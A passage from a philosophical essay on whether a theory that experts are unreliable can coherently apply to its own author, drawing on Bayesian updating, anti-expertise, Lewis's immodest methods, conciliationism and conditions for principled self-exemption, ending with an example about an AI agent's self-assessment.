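So the report is four times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. If he started at 0.5, he should move up to 0.8, and if he started at 0.2, he should move up to 0.5. He ends at 0.6 only if he started at about 0.27. The first rule gives 0.6 whatever he thought beforehand, so to use it he has to ignore everything else he knows about consultants. The result still shows that he can apply the theory to itself and arrive at a stable credence between belief and rejection, but he shouldn't treat 0.6 as a measure of how well the evidence supports the theory.

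The Bayesian figures also assume that her chance of getting this question right is the same as the general success rate. *Undermining and confirmation* warns against taking such numbers straight from a hypothesis. Its example uses accounts of chance on which the actual pattern of tosses helps determine a coin's chance of landing heads. The hypothesis that a coin is fair assigns a tiny probability to its landing heads every time. But on these accounts, a coin that always landed heads wouldn't be fair, so someone who supposes that it is fair should give no credence to its always landing heads. The director has to ask how often consultants would write this particular report, and their general record may be a poor guide to that.

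### Evidence from a faulty source

The director can become more confident that consultants are unreliable because a consultant told him so, which may seem strange. Elga (2025) describes a similar case in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*. You swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin, then look at the label, which describes a drug called Labelscramble that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you believe you have taken Labelscramble, you can't trust your reading of the label, so you seem to have no grounds for your belief. But if you believe you haven't, you seem to have no reason to doubt your eyes, so you should believe the label, which says you have.

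Elga thinks you can escape this circle. Suppose you were certain beforehand that the bottle had the right label, that your eyes were perfect unless you took a hallucinogen, and that Labelscramble was the only hallucinogen around. You could then have seen those words only if you had taken Labelscramble, so you should now be certain that you have. You can conclude this without trusting your eyesight, because the experience was much more likely if you had taken the drug than if you hadn't. Elga thinks the case seems paradoxical because people find it counterintuitive that a faculty's output can be evidence both that the faculty is malfunctioning and that it happens to be right this time.

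The answer changes if you already had other suspicions, such as that there were many other hallucinogens around, that someone had labelled the bottles at random, or that your eyes were failing. If each of these was about equally plausible and about equally likely to make you see those words, you should be confident that something is wrong, but not very confident that it is Labelscramble. And if Labelscramble makes people see a hundred random characters, which would almost always be gibberish, then a readable label is almost decisive evidence that you haven't taken it. A mix-up of the labels of real drugs would explain what you see far better.

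A consultant's damning report on consultants' work is evidence that something is wrong with that work, but the problem may be only with her own. The director is likely to suspect that she miscounted, drew a bad sample, or guessed that he wanted to cut the budget. If she had claimed that consultants write at random, the fact that her report made sense would be evidence against that claim.

Elga uses the same method for Boltzmann brains. Several writers have argued that someone can't stably believe that they are one, because they would have to distrust the cosmology that led them to the belief. Elga replies that whether they can depends on how likely their evidence is on each hypothesis. Suppose that, in a universe large enough to contain many Boltzmann brains, we should expect to be one of them. The range of possible experiences is arguably far wider for a randomly formed brain than for a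 human, so any particular human-like experience is much less likely for a Boltzmann brain. On those assumptions, we should conclude that the universe is small, even though our cosmological evidence seems to favour a large one. The large-universe theory fails because it makes our experiences too improbable, which is an ordinary reason for rejecting a theory.

### News about one's own reliability

Unlike the director, who is judging someone else, the consultant has to decide what to believe about herself. Egan and Elga (2005) show in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* that this can be a different problem. They think that learning that a faculty is unreliable calls for a very different response from learning that it is anti-reliable.

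Someone who learns that a faculty is unreliable should hold the beliefs it produced less strongly and give them up more readily given contrary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Egan and Elga's example of a teacher with a failing memory who thinks that a student's name is Sarah. He is 99% confident if he ignores his memory problem and 90% confident if he allows for it. Then he overhears someone call her Kate. Suppose he is twenty times as likely to hear this if her name isn't Sarah. If he was 99% confident, he should still be about 83% confident that she is Sarah. If he was 90% confident, he should drop to about 31% and start calling her Kate.

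It is harder to accept that one is anti-reliable. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls someone an *anti-expert* about a claim if they believe it and it is false, or don't believe it and it is true. Suppose the consultant believes that consultants are unreliable, and knows that she does. If she also believes that she is an anti-expert about this claim, she has to conclude that consultants are reliable, which contradicts her first belief. If she doesn't believe that consultants are unreliable, and knows this, then believing that she is an anti-expert commits her to the claim that they are. So if her beliefs are consistent and she knows what they are, she can't believe that she is an anti-expert about this claim.

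A similar limit applies to degrees of belief. If the consultant knows she is more than 99% confident of a claim, she can't also think there is even a 5% chance that she is confidently wrong about it. Her credence that she is mistaken has to match her credence that the claim is false, which is less than 1%.

This limits how she can apply the 40% figure to herself. She can believe that only 40% of her old reports were right, provided she no longer believes all of them. But if she now believes a hundred claims and considers each more likely true than not, she must expect more than fifty to be true, so she can't also expect only forty. If she accepts the 40% figure for her warehouse recommendations, she should have a credence of about 0.4 in each. She can still recommend those sites, but she should stop believing that they are the best.

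Someone who learned that she was usually wrong on yes-or-no questions might think of reversing all her answers. But if the fault affects whatever she ends up believing, the reversed answers will be wrong too. Egan and Elga conclude that the only stable response is to suspend judgment. They hold that it can be reasonable to count someone else as an anti-expert but never oneself, whatever the evidence. Someone else, such as her director, can reverse her answers because her fault doesn't affect his beliefs.

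The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article objects that this leaves people without a reason to change their minds. The consultant, for example, has no reason to revise her views if she gives no credence to the possibility that she is an anti-expert. Egan and Elga answer that she should believe she *has been* one. The article replies that a belief about her past self can't justify a change in her present views. It also objects that the teacher's calculation begins after he has dropped from 99% to 90%, so it doesn't explain why he should drop.

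I think the answer about the past can work in many cases, because people keep the opinions that their earlier methods gave them. If the consultant decided last month that a merger would succeed, and now learns that her method was bad, she has a reason to reconsider the merger even if nothing is wrong with her today. The answer is less convincing when the fault is still present. The encyclopedia discusses a doctor who diagnoses an embolism and then realises that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should surely doubt her diagnosis, but she is still just as tired when she reconsiders it.

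*Bayesianism and self-doubt* (2020) instead recommends that people who think they are impaired now, but weren't before, return to the probabilities they had at an earlier time. It compares them to people who have lost some of their memory. If the consultant came to suspect that the project had impaired her judgment, she would return to what she thought of consultants before it began. *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito 2010) rejects Egan and Elga's conclusion for agents like us, and describes cases in which real people become more rational by calling themselves anti-experts. Sorensen's proof doesn't rule this out, since it concerns people whose beliefs are consistent and who know what they believe. A person who knows that her beliefs are inconsistent might benefit from a written reminder that she is usually wrong about a subject.

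### The reductio reply

The consultant may protest that she never asked anyone to trust consultants and is only showing what follows if one does. Her argument is then a *reductio ad absurdum*, which assumes a claim in order to derive a contradiction from it. She argues that if consultants are reliable, her finding that they are unreliable is true, so they are unreliable. She concludes that they are unreliable whether or not one starts by assuming they are reliable.

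This argument works if "reliable" means "always right". Suppose that every consultant's report is correct. Then her report is correct, and it concludes that most consultants' reports are wrong. This contradicts the assumption, so the assumption is false. The director can reach this conclusion without her evidence and without trusting her. But he learns very little, because any two contradictory reports would have shown the same thing, and he probably never thought that consultants were infallible. The argument would be a problem for a colleague whose policy was to believe every consultant, since she would have to believe the one who advised against that policy. Some rules for handling disagreement face a similar difficulty, because people disagree about the rules themselves.

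If consultants are 90% accurate, there is no contradiction, because her report can be one of the 10% that are wrong. Her finding that they are 40% accurate would then certainly be wrong, so she can't use the 90% rate to argue that her report is probably right and that consultants therefore probably aren't 90% accurate. That argument repeats the mistake about the sealed envelope. She can say only that reliable consultants would rarely make such a mistake. On the earlier figures, her report is four times as likely if consultants are bad, which is evidence for her theory but far from proof.

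She could get closer to a proof if more reports shared her conclusion. Suppose that 15 of 100 reports conclude that fewer than 90 of the 100 are correct. If that conclusion were false, at least 90 reports would be correct. But these 15 would be wrong, leaving at most 85 correct, which is a contradiction. The conclusion must therefore be true, however badly the 15 reports were researched. With only five such reports the argument fails, because all five could be wrong and the other 95 right. In general, a reductio against 90% accuracy works only if more than a tenth of the class denies it. Even then, it would show only that accuracy is below 90%, and a consultant who wanted to convince the director that it is 40% would still have to find her list.

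## Rules of belief that advise against themselves

The colleague's rule was to believe every consultant, and one of them advised her against it. A rule isn't true or false, so it can't refute itself, but following it can give someone a reason to stop following it. The counterpart of strong reflexivity for rules is that a person who used a rule to decide which rule to trust would choose that same rule.

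### Lewis on immodest methods

David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) applies this test to inductive methods, which are systematic ways of letting evidence determine how strongly to believe things. Anyone choosing a method wants the most accurate one, but to know which one that is, they would already have to know the facts they want to estimate. The best they can do is pick the method with the highest estimated accuracy, and they need a method to make that estimate too. Lewis compares them to shoppers trying to choose a consumer magazine when every magazine publishes its own ranking of consumer magazines. The shoppers would first have to know which magazine's ranking to use.

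Let $A(C)$ be the accuracy of a method $C$, and let $E_C[A(C) \mid e]$ be the estimate of that accuracy that someone using $C$ would make on evidence $e$. This is the average of the possible values, weighted by the probabilities that $C$ assigns them. Lewis calls $C$ *immodest* if

$$E_C[A(C) \mid e] \ge E_C[A(C') \mid e] \quad \text{for every rival } C'.$$

People who use an immodest method never estimate that a rival is more accurate. Lewis calls immodesty a necessary condition for "stable trust" because someone who trusts a method that isn't immodest also trusts its estimate that some other method is better, so he should switch. If the new method isn't immodest either, he should switch again.

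The director can run into this problem with a simple sample. Suppose his company has bought a hundred reports, and he has checked ten and found four correct. Lewis studied a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In this case they amount to adding $\lambda$ imaginary reports to the sample, half of them correct, so that the estimated chance that the next report is correct is

$$\frac{4 + \lambda/2}{10 + \lambda}.$$

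A larger $\lambda$ makes the director more cautious about learning from his sample. With $\lambda = 2$, he estimates about 42%. But if he puts his figures into Lewis's equations, which measure accuracy by squared error, he finds that a $\lambda$ of about 9 would be most accurate by his own estimate. If he switches to 9, he will prefer about 15. He stops preferring a different value only at about 29, where he estimates 47%.

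Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any such evidence, but that method is sometimes terrible. If the director had checked a single report and found it correct, the only immodest method would be $\lambda = 0$, and he would have to be certain that the next report was correct too. Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and blamed the measure of accuracy. Stephen Spielman proposed ignoring a method's accuracy in circumstances that the evidence rules out. With that change, according to *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), every method in the family is immodest on any evidence, so the test no longer helps anyone choose between them.

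Immodesty is not enough to earn trust. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who says her crystal ball is reliable because she looked into it to find out, and the answer was "Yes".

Immodesty also depends on the alternatives, which matters for anyone who tells people to distrust experts. Suppose the consultant advises the director to ignore consultants when he chooses a warehouse site, and his only alternative is to guess. By her own figures, consultants are right about sites far more often than guesses are, so a director who trusts those figures should reject her advice.

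### Conciliationism applied to itself

Rules for handling disagreement face a sharper version of this problem. Fleisher's *How to Endorse Conciliationism* uses a standard example in which two friends split a restaurant bill and each works out the share. One gets \$43 and the other \$45, and neither has reason to think the other is worse at arithmetic. Many philosophers think both should become less confident.

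According to *conciliationism*, if you learn that an epistemic peer has a different credence from yours, you should normally move significantly closer to theirs. An *epistemic peer* is someone who has the same evidence as you and is equally good at assessing it. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga argued for a strong version, the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. On the opposing view, *steadfastness*, you may keep your original credence, at least in many cases.

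Philosophers disagree about conciliationism itself, and many of them are each other's peers. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, imagines how this would affect Connie, a conciliationist:

1. Connie studies the arguments alone and reaches a credence of 0.99 in conciliationism.
2. She meets Steadman, whom she considers her equal in philosophy, and learns that he is just as confident of steadfastness. They go through all the arguments, but neither is persuaded.
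3. Her view applies to disagreements on any subject, so it applies to this one.
4. She gives his judgment the same weight as her own and lowers her credence in conciliationism to about 0.5.

This would happen even if conciliationism were true and Connie had assessed every argument correctly. So the view is self-undermining, not self-refuting. Christensen points out that this may not be very troubling so far, since evidence is sometimes misleading. If all philosophers came to accept conciliationism, they could believe it without difficulty.

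Connie may not be able to stay at 0.5, though. She now thinks there is an even chance that steadfastness is right, in which case she should have ignored Steadman and stayed at 0.99. If she splits the difference between the two rules, she goes up to about 0.75. But then she is fairly confident of conciliationism again, so she should concede more, and she drops to about 0.62. Matt Weiner showed that adjustments of this kind can have a stable end point. Here it is the solution of

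$$x = 0.5x + 0.99(1-x),$$

which is about 0.66.

This resembles the equation the director tried on the consultant's report and has a similar fault. The more probable Connie thinks conciliationism is, the more weight she gives to the rule that lowers her credence in it. Christensen thinks this reasoning looks incoherent, but he attributes the problem to the policy of averaging the two rules. Conciliationism itself only required her to move her credence to 0.5.

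The more serious problem concerns her other beliefs. Knoks's *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation* describes a case called Double Disagreement. You are a conciliationist who believes in free will. Your friend Milo, a metaphysician, denies that we have free will, and your friend Evelyn, an epistemologist, denies that you should give up well-reasoned beliefs because a peer disagrees. Because of Milo, you should give up your belief in free will. But because of Evelyn, you should give up conciliationism, and then Milo's disagreement no longer seems to be a reason to give up your belief, so you may keep it. Conciliationism seems to lead you to both conclusions.

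### Elga's consumer magazine

Elga thinks this kind of inconsistency refutes conciliationism as a rule for every subject. In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010), he develops Lewis's comparison with consumer magazines. Suppose *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X and also to follow the advice of *Smart Shopper*, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Readers can't follow all of this advice.

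Elga argues that inductive methods work the same way. Suppose method M requires you to adopt one set of beliefs if you see lightning and then a rainbow. But M also requires you to switch to method N as soon as you see lightning, and N requires a different set of beliefs once you see the rainbow. M then gives you incompatible instructions for the same experience. A milder form of this conflict arises if Connie becomes less sure of conciliationism without rejecting it, because she should then respond to later disagreements a little differently from how conciliationism requires.

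Elga's solution is a *partly conciliatory* view, on which people should move toward the other side's position in disagreements about most things, but not about how to respond to disagreement. He admits that this looks like special pleading. In his reply, an imaginary reader complains that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine twenty-eight years in a row, and asks the editors to judge magazines as rigorously as they judge toasters. The editors can answer that it would be inconsistent to offer their recommendations as good ones while calling contrary recommendations better.

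According to Elga, the same is true of any *fundamental* rule, meaning one whose application no other rule governs or evaluates. To be consistent, such a rule can't allow doubts about its own correctness. The exemption therefore comes from a general requirement on rules, not from anything specific to disagreement.

This answers the charge that the exemption is ad hoc, but it gives no reason to adopt the exempted rule. A steadfast philosopher, who never changes her mind because of disagreement, can consistently apply that policy to disagreements about the policy itself. Lewis's fortune-teller is consistent too. The editors could also be consistent in another way, by withdrawing their recommendation of toaster X if their own tests showed that *Smart Shopper* gave better advice.

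Christensen agrees that the exemption isn't clearly ad hoc, but he finds it hard to accept. Someone who adopts Elga's view has to think through a long series of difficult arguments, as she would on any other philosophical question, and she knows she often gets such questions wrong. If equally good or better philosophers reject the view, it is hard to see how she can remain certain of it. She could suppose that her reasoning is unusually reliable on this topic, but nothing about the topic suggests that. She could instead suppose that she got lucky this time, but then she needs a reason to think that she got lucky rather than her opponents.

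Elga's exemption doesn't cover the consultant in any case. Her rule against taking consultants' word isn't fundamental, because the director can evaluate it by his ordinary ways of weighing evidence. Any exemption for her report would need a different justification. Elga's argument could apply only to someone whose distrust of experts was part of her most basic method of forming beliefs, and it would apply equally to someone whose most basic method included trusting every expert.

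### Replies that accept self-application

Christensen suspects that Elga's argument proves too much. Suppose you reach a conclusion about a complex issue after ten minutes' thought, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought about it at length and independently and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. Surely you should become less confident. But someone could arrive at this principle itself after ten minutes' thought, then learn that many smarter people reject it. If Elga's argument refutes conciliationism, it refutes this modest principle too. *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?* (Weintraub 2023) also treats self-undermining as a problem for many views about disagreement, to varying degrees.

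Christensen also finds a hidden premise in the argument, which is that Connie's doubts about a rule should change how far she follows it. Without this premise, she could lower her confidence in free will because of Milo and her confidence in conciliationism because of Evelyn. She would have obeyed conciliationism in both cases, with no conflict. The premise is an example of what Christensen calls a *level-connection*, a link between what someone believes and what she thinks it is rational to believe. It would be awkward for a conciliationist to deny that there is any such link, because it is the reason disagreement matters. Milo's disagreement is supposed to make Connie less confident in free will by giving her a reason to think her confidence is higher than her evidence supports.

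One way to keep the link is to follow conciliationism without believing it, on the grounds that it is at least closer to the truth than steadfastness. Bryan Frances proposed something like this. Christensen replies that steadfast philosophers think their view is closer to the truth, so Connie's peers disagree with her about this weaker claim too.

He concludes that Connie faces two genuine ideals that can conflict: she should take evidence of her own mistakes seriously, and her beliefs should fit her view of what is rational. When she has good evidence against a correct rule, she may have to fall short of one ideal whatever she believes, but this doesn't show that either ideal is mistaken. Even someone who wrote down the single best rule for every situation would probably find that skilled philosophers rejected it, and would be unreasonable to be certain of it.

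Christensen doubts that there is a tidy formula for balancing the two ideals, and he admits that his view might look like a "get out of jail free" card for people with incoherent beliefs. He answers that these conflicts arise only when people reflect critically on their own thinking. The consultant would face one if she did her count properly and then realised that her finding gave her reason to doubt that finding. She should then be less confident in it, even if she had made no mistake, but her discomfort would not be evidence that consultants are reliable. If she had instead left out the reports that didn't suit her, she couldn't blame a conflict of ideals.

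Fleisher instead questions whether Connie has to give up a view just because she is no longer justified in believing it. He thinks researchers can *endorse* a theory, meaning that they resiliently commit to advocating it while they investigate it. Connie can therefore keep endorsing conciliationism after her credence in it falls below one half. Fleisher stresses that the problem depends on present disagreement and could disappear if philosophers came to agree. He wants conciliationists to be able to pursue their theory rationally until then. *No Hope for Conciliationism* argues that conciliationists should abandon their view if it is almost certainly hopeless, as they should any such view.

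Endorsement would allow the consultant to keep defending her theory and looking for better evidence. Endorsement is less useful to the director, who has to decide whether to cut the consulting budget and wants to know how likely the theory is to be true. Fleisher argues in *A Defense of Endorsement* (2024) that endorsement can be sincere because it isn't deceptive. That seems right among researchers who expect each other to champion theories they don't fully believe. But if the consultant knows that the director thinks her report states what she believes, she should tell him that it doesn't.

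Knoks defends conciliationism with a formal model of reasoning that uses default rules, which allow a conclusion unless something interferes. If you learn that Tweety is a bird, you can conclude by default that Tweety flies. If you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, another rule lets you conclude that Tweety doesn't fly, and a third removes the first rule from consideration. Tweety is still a bird, but you no longer conclude from this that Tweety flies. Knoks introduces rules of the third type to model conciliatory reasoning, in which evidence that you may have made a mistake can stop you from relying on an argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

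Knoks concludes that conciliationism doesn't give inconsistent advice in Double Disagreement. In some such cases, you should give up your belief in conciliationism and still become less confident of free will because Milo disagrees. Knoks argues that this is reasonable, though it sounds odd, once we take degrees of confidence into account. A person can stop believing conciliationism without becoming convinced of steadfastness. If she thinks there is still a fair chance that Milo's disagreement matters, it would be strange for her to be as sure of free will as she was before she met him. *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?* goes further and suggests that it might be right to go on conciliating however objectionable this seems to oneself or to others. This differs from Elga's dogmatism about the rule itself, because people would be dogmatic in what they do.

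The director can reason in the same way. Suppose the consultant's report persuades him that consultants are unreliable, and he then loses confidence in that conclusion because she is a consultant too. He doesn't have to trust consultants again, since his doubts about her finding are not evidence that they are usually right. He can remain undecided about her theory and still check the next report before acting on it.

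People may also use a theory of unreliability to protect their own opinions from disagreement. Richard Fumerton, in a chapter summarised by Feldman and Warfield, argues that a philosopher can discount a peer's disagreement on the grounds that philosophers are generally unreliable on that sort of question. He admits that this also casts doubt on the philosopher's own reliability. If she applies the discount fairly, she should give equally little weight to her peer's opinion and her own, and she will probably come close to suspending judgment. Splitting the difference with her peer would often have had much the same result.

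## When a theory may exempt itself

Fumerton's philosopher had to discount her own opinion along with her peer's because there was no relevant difference between them. The consultant may reply that she does differ from the consultants she counted. Suppose the director paid her in advance and told her he would never hire her again. She then had little to gain by pleasing him, and perhaps the 40% figure doesn't apply to her report. If so, she has a *principled exemption*, meaning that her theory excludes her from its verdict for a relevant reason that someone can check independently.

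### Four conditions

Like the two forms of reflexivity, the test for such an exemption has to be a working proposal. It has four conditions:

1. *Relevance.* The difference between the theorist and the target class bears on whatever the theory blames for the failures of that class.
2. *Independent evidence.* Nobody has to assume the theory in order to show that the difference exists or that it matters.
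3. *Equal access.* The theory gives the same exemption to any member of the target class who differs in the same way.
4. *Checkability.* People other than the theorist can find out whether she really is different.

If consultants go wrong because they want more work from the client, then a consultant's contract, not her doctorate, is relevant to whether the theory applies to her. A theory that only counts failures, without naming a cause, can't meet the first condition, because nobody can tell which differences matter. Its author could only point to the success rate of reports that resemble hers, which brings back the reference class problem.

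The second condition stops her from arguing that she must be a good judge of consultants because she saw through the others. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) discusses this kind of reasoning, which is usually called bootstrapping. A bootstrapper dismisses warnings about her reliability by appealing to the conclusions they call into question. Agolli points out that citing a track record isn't bootstrapping if someone established the record by comparing past conclusions with the facts.

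Equal access requires only that the theory would treat other consultants as it treats her if they had contracts like hers. The director can test the exemption by checking how often consultants with that kind of contract have been right. Suppose that 40 of the 100 old reports were correct, and that 20 of the 100 came from consultants with such contracts. If 15 of those 20 were correct, compared with 25 of the other 80, the contract seems to make a difference. She can then claim the exemption, but she should also stop saying that consultants in general are unreliable. If only 8 of the 20 were correct, the same 40% as for all the reports, the contract gives the director no reason to trust her more, and she may also be wrong about what causes the unreliability.

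She might also be different in a way nobody else can detect, such as being unusually honest. Her exemption could then be correct, but the director would have only her word for it, which is what he is trying to assess. The fourth condition therefore concerns what she can ask him to believe.

A theorist whose exemption meets all four conditions may still be unreliable. The exemption removes one reason to doubt her, but she may have been careless, and strong reflexivity still requires her to meet the standard she set for others.

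### A theory of intuition that makes exceptions

Some theories of expert failure have built-in exemptions. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while Gary Klein studied professionals, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out where each of them was right, and concluded that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains valid cues, meaning signs that really indicate what is happening or will happen, and they have enough opportunity to learn those cues. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under conditions they can specify.

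Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that infants were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The infections had early signs, which the nurses had learned from seeing many sick infants, although at first they couldn't say what the signs were. A share trader has no such signs to learn, because if public information showed where a share was heading, its price would already reflect it. Practice can even teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease and made his hunches seem right.

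These exemptions do well on the four conditions. According to the theory, experts fail because they lack cues or practice, and the nurses have both. Researchers can look for cues without assuming that the nurses are right, and a trader who found a market with learnable cues would qualify too. The exemption applies to a task rather than a person, since auditors who judge accounts receivable well may be much worse at spotting fraud.

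The same theory gives reason to doubt a critic who simply feels that a whole profession is mistaken, because few people have judged hundreds of professions and then learned which of their judgments were right. It gives less reason to doubt the consultant, who counted reports and looked up what happened.

### Feeling less biased than others

Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet the feeling persisted.

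People make a similar mistake about bias. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate how much they and the average American showed eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students may be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers next asked 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but didn't disappear, with averages of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates.

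The second experiment bears more directly on exemptions. It had three steps:

1. The researchers asked 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness. Of these, 79 rated themselves better than average overall.
2. The students then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves better than average on qualities they consider positive.
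3. They said how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them, compared with the ratings they had just given.

Only 24% of the 79 said that they had rated themselves too favourably. Another 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of them were surely right, since some students are better than average. But if only about half of the 91 really were, at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves, and only 19 admitted it. ("Average" is vague enough to make this a rough calculation.)

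In the third experiment, pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the experimenter randomly told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test more valid than their partner did. On a seven-point scale, the students in those pairs rated their partner's opinion of the test as more influenced by the score (4.30) than their own (3.57). Answers to a second question, about a "self-protective" tendency, showed a smaller difference that could easily have been due to chance.

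These groups were small and mostly made up of students at one university, but the main finding has held up. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the original studies with nearly a thousand participants and again found that people rated themselves as less biased than others. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) notes that even children often do this.

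The consultant's sincere belief that she wasn't trying to please the director is therefore weak evidence that she wasn't. She may be a better judge of other faults. In their survey about classmates, Pronin and colleagues found no such gap for procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take, all of which people tend to notice sooner or later. A critic is more likely to know that her forecasts failed than that her loyalties affected them.

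### Outsiders, incentives and formal methods

A director who can't trust how experts see themselves needs other evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and lists five things to look at:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each side
- how other people qualified to judge them rate the two, including through credentials
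- their interests and biases
- their past records.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are signs of reliability but doubts that laypeople can use them when they most need to. In persistent disputes, both sides have skilled debaters, qualified supporters and an account of the other side's bias. Deciding which account is right takes much of the expertise the layperson lacks. The four conditions face this objection too, since it may take an expert to say whether a difference bears on the cause of failure. Sometimes no expert is needed, as when the director looks up a contract.

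Critics often claim an exemption because they are outsiders. This meets the first condition if the theory attributes unreliability to loyalty to the profession, but not if it attributes it to the difficulty of the subject. Levy cites work on *epistemic trespassing*, in which experts in one field pass judgment on questions in another. Trespassers are usually less reliable than experts in that field, so an outsider needs another reason to expect to do better, such as a bad record across the whole field. Equal access also limits what she gains, because any exemption for being an outsider also covers outsiders who defend the profession. The director then has to choose between them on other grounds.

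Better incentives make a stronger case for exemption. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this difference might come from the drugs that companies chose to study. But someone who knew nothing else about two such studies would have reason to put more trust in the one without company funding. Levy replies that most people have incentives. Many scientists depend on grants for their salaries, and they care about prestige. A critic of experts may want readers for her book, or a reputation for seeing what others missed. So she has to show that she lacks the incentive she blames for the experts' mistakes, and that she hasn't replaced it with another that biases her as strongly towards her own view.

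Formal methods can also remove a cause of failure. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated because, unlike the clinicians, they were consistent. Someone who blames experts' errors on inconsistency can therefore exempt a conclusion she reached by a fixed formula, provided she also exempts experts who use one.

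But a formula helps only with the steps it replaces. In another study they describe, methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose unsuitable sample sizes when they relied on intuition, although they knew the rules for calculating them. The consultant's percentage is a simple calculation, but she had to decide which reports to include and whether each conclusion was correct. If she blames consultants' errors on wishful judgment, she can't exempt her own report just because it ends in a percentage.

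### A better record

Goldman thinks a past record may be the layperson's best evidence. An ordinary person today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see for themselves. If someone repeatedly answers such questions correctly before other people can, laypeople can conclude that she knows something they don't, even if they never learn how she does it.

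Levy objects that records are often less clear than this. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Where a record is clear, people have usually consulted it already, so the remaining disputes tend to be ones where the two sides disagree about what counts as success.

A good record can mislead even when nobody disputes it. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a critic on 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The expert alone is right on $0.9 \times 0.2 = 18\%$ of questions and the critic alone on $0.1 \times 0.8 = 8\%$, so the critic's share of the disagreements is

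$$\frac{0.08}{0.18 + 0.08} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31.$$

When the expert and the critic disagree, the expert is right more often than not. But if their mistakes are independent, the expert is wrong in about 31% of these disagreements, roughly three times the expert's overall error rate of 10%. If their mistakes aren't independent, the critic could be right in anywhere from none of the disagreements, if the critic is wrong whenever the expert is, to a third of them, if the two are never wrong together.

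An average over all disagreements can also hide a pattern. Suppose the expert and the critic have judged 1,000 proposed mergers with the accuracies above and disagreed about 260. In 90 of those, the expert favoured the merger and the critic opposed it, and the critic was right 60 times. In the other 170, the critic favoured the merger and the expert opposed it, and the critic was right only 20 times. Overall, the critic was right in 80 of the 260 disagreements, or 31%, but a director who knew this breakdown would listen when the critic opposed a merger that the expert favoured.

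A critic's overall record, whether better or worse than the experts', doesn't determine whether she deserves belief in a particular kind of dispute. To justify an exemption by her record, she needs to show how often she was right when she disagreed with experts on similar questions.

### A higher level of analysis

A critic of forecasters may say that she makes no forecasts herself and only studies people who do. This could exempt her if forecasters fail because the future is hard to predict, but not if they fail because they please their clients, since someone who writes about forecasters can do that too. The exemption is also nearly useless on its own, because any critic can claim it. A second critic could study the first, claim to be a level higher still, and exempt himself from her verdict, so the latest critic would always prevail. Goldman counts the opinions of "meta-experts", who appraise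 other experts, as evidence, but Levy points out that the layperson then has to decide which meta-experts to trust.

Agolli examines conflicts between an AI agent's conclusions and its self-assessment, the part of the agent that judges whether those conclusions are justified. Under a rule Agolli calls the *veto*, the agent should give up any conclusion its self-assessment rejects. Agolli argues that this rule can make the agent worse, even though the rule may seem obvious.

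The argument uses an invented example of a thousand conclusions, each of which has drawn a warning from a reliable evaluator that the reasoning behind it is defective. The warning is correct in 900 cases. The agent keeps a conclusion only if an internal signal is present, and this signal is much more common when the reasoning was sound. The self-assessment can't detect the signal, and relies on a separate check that the agent doesn't use in deciding what to keep. The cases divide as follows:

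| What the agent does | Self-assessment | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Drops the conclusion | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Drops the conclusion | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the thousand conclusions. But the veto affects only the 101 that the agent would keep and the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of those. If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each defective one it keeps, the veto lowers its score from 50 to 37.

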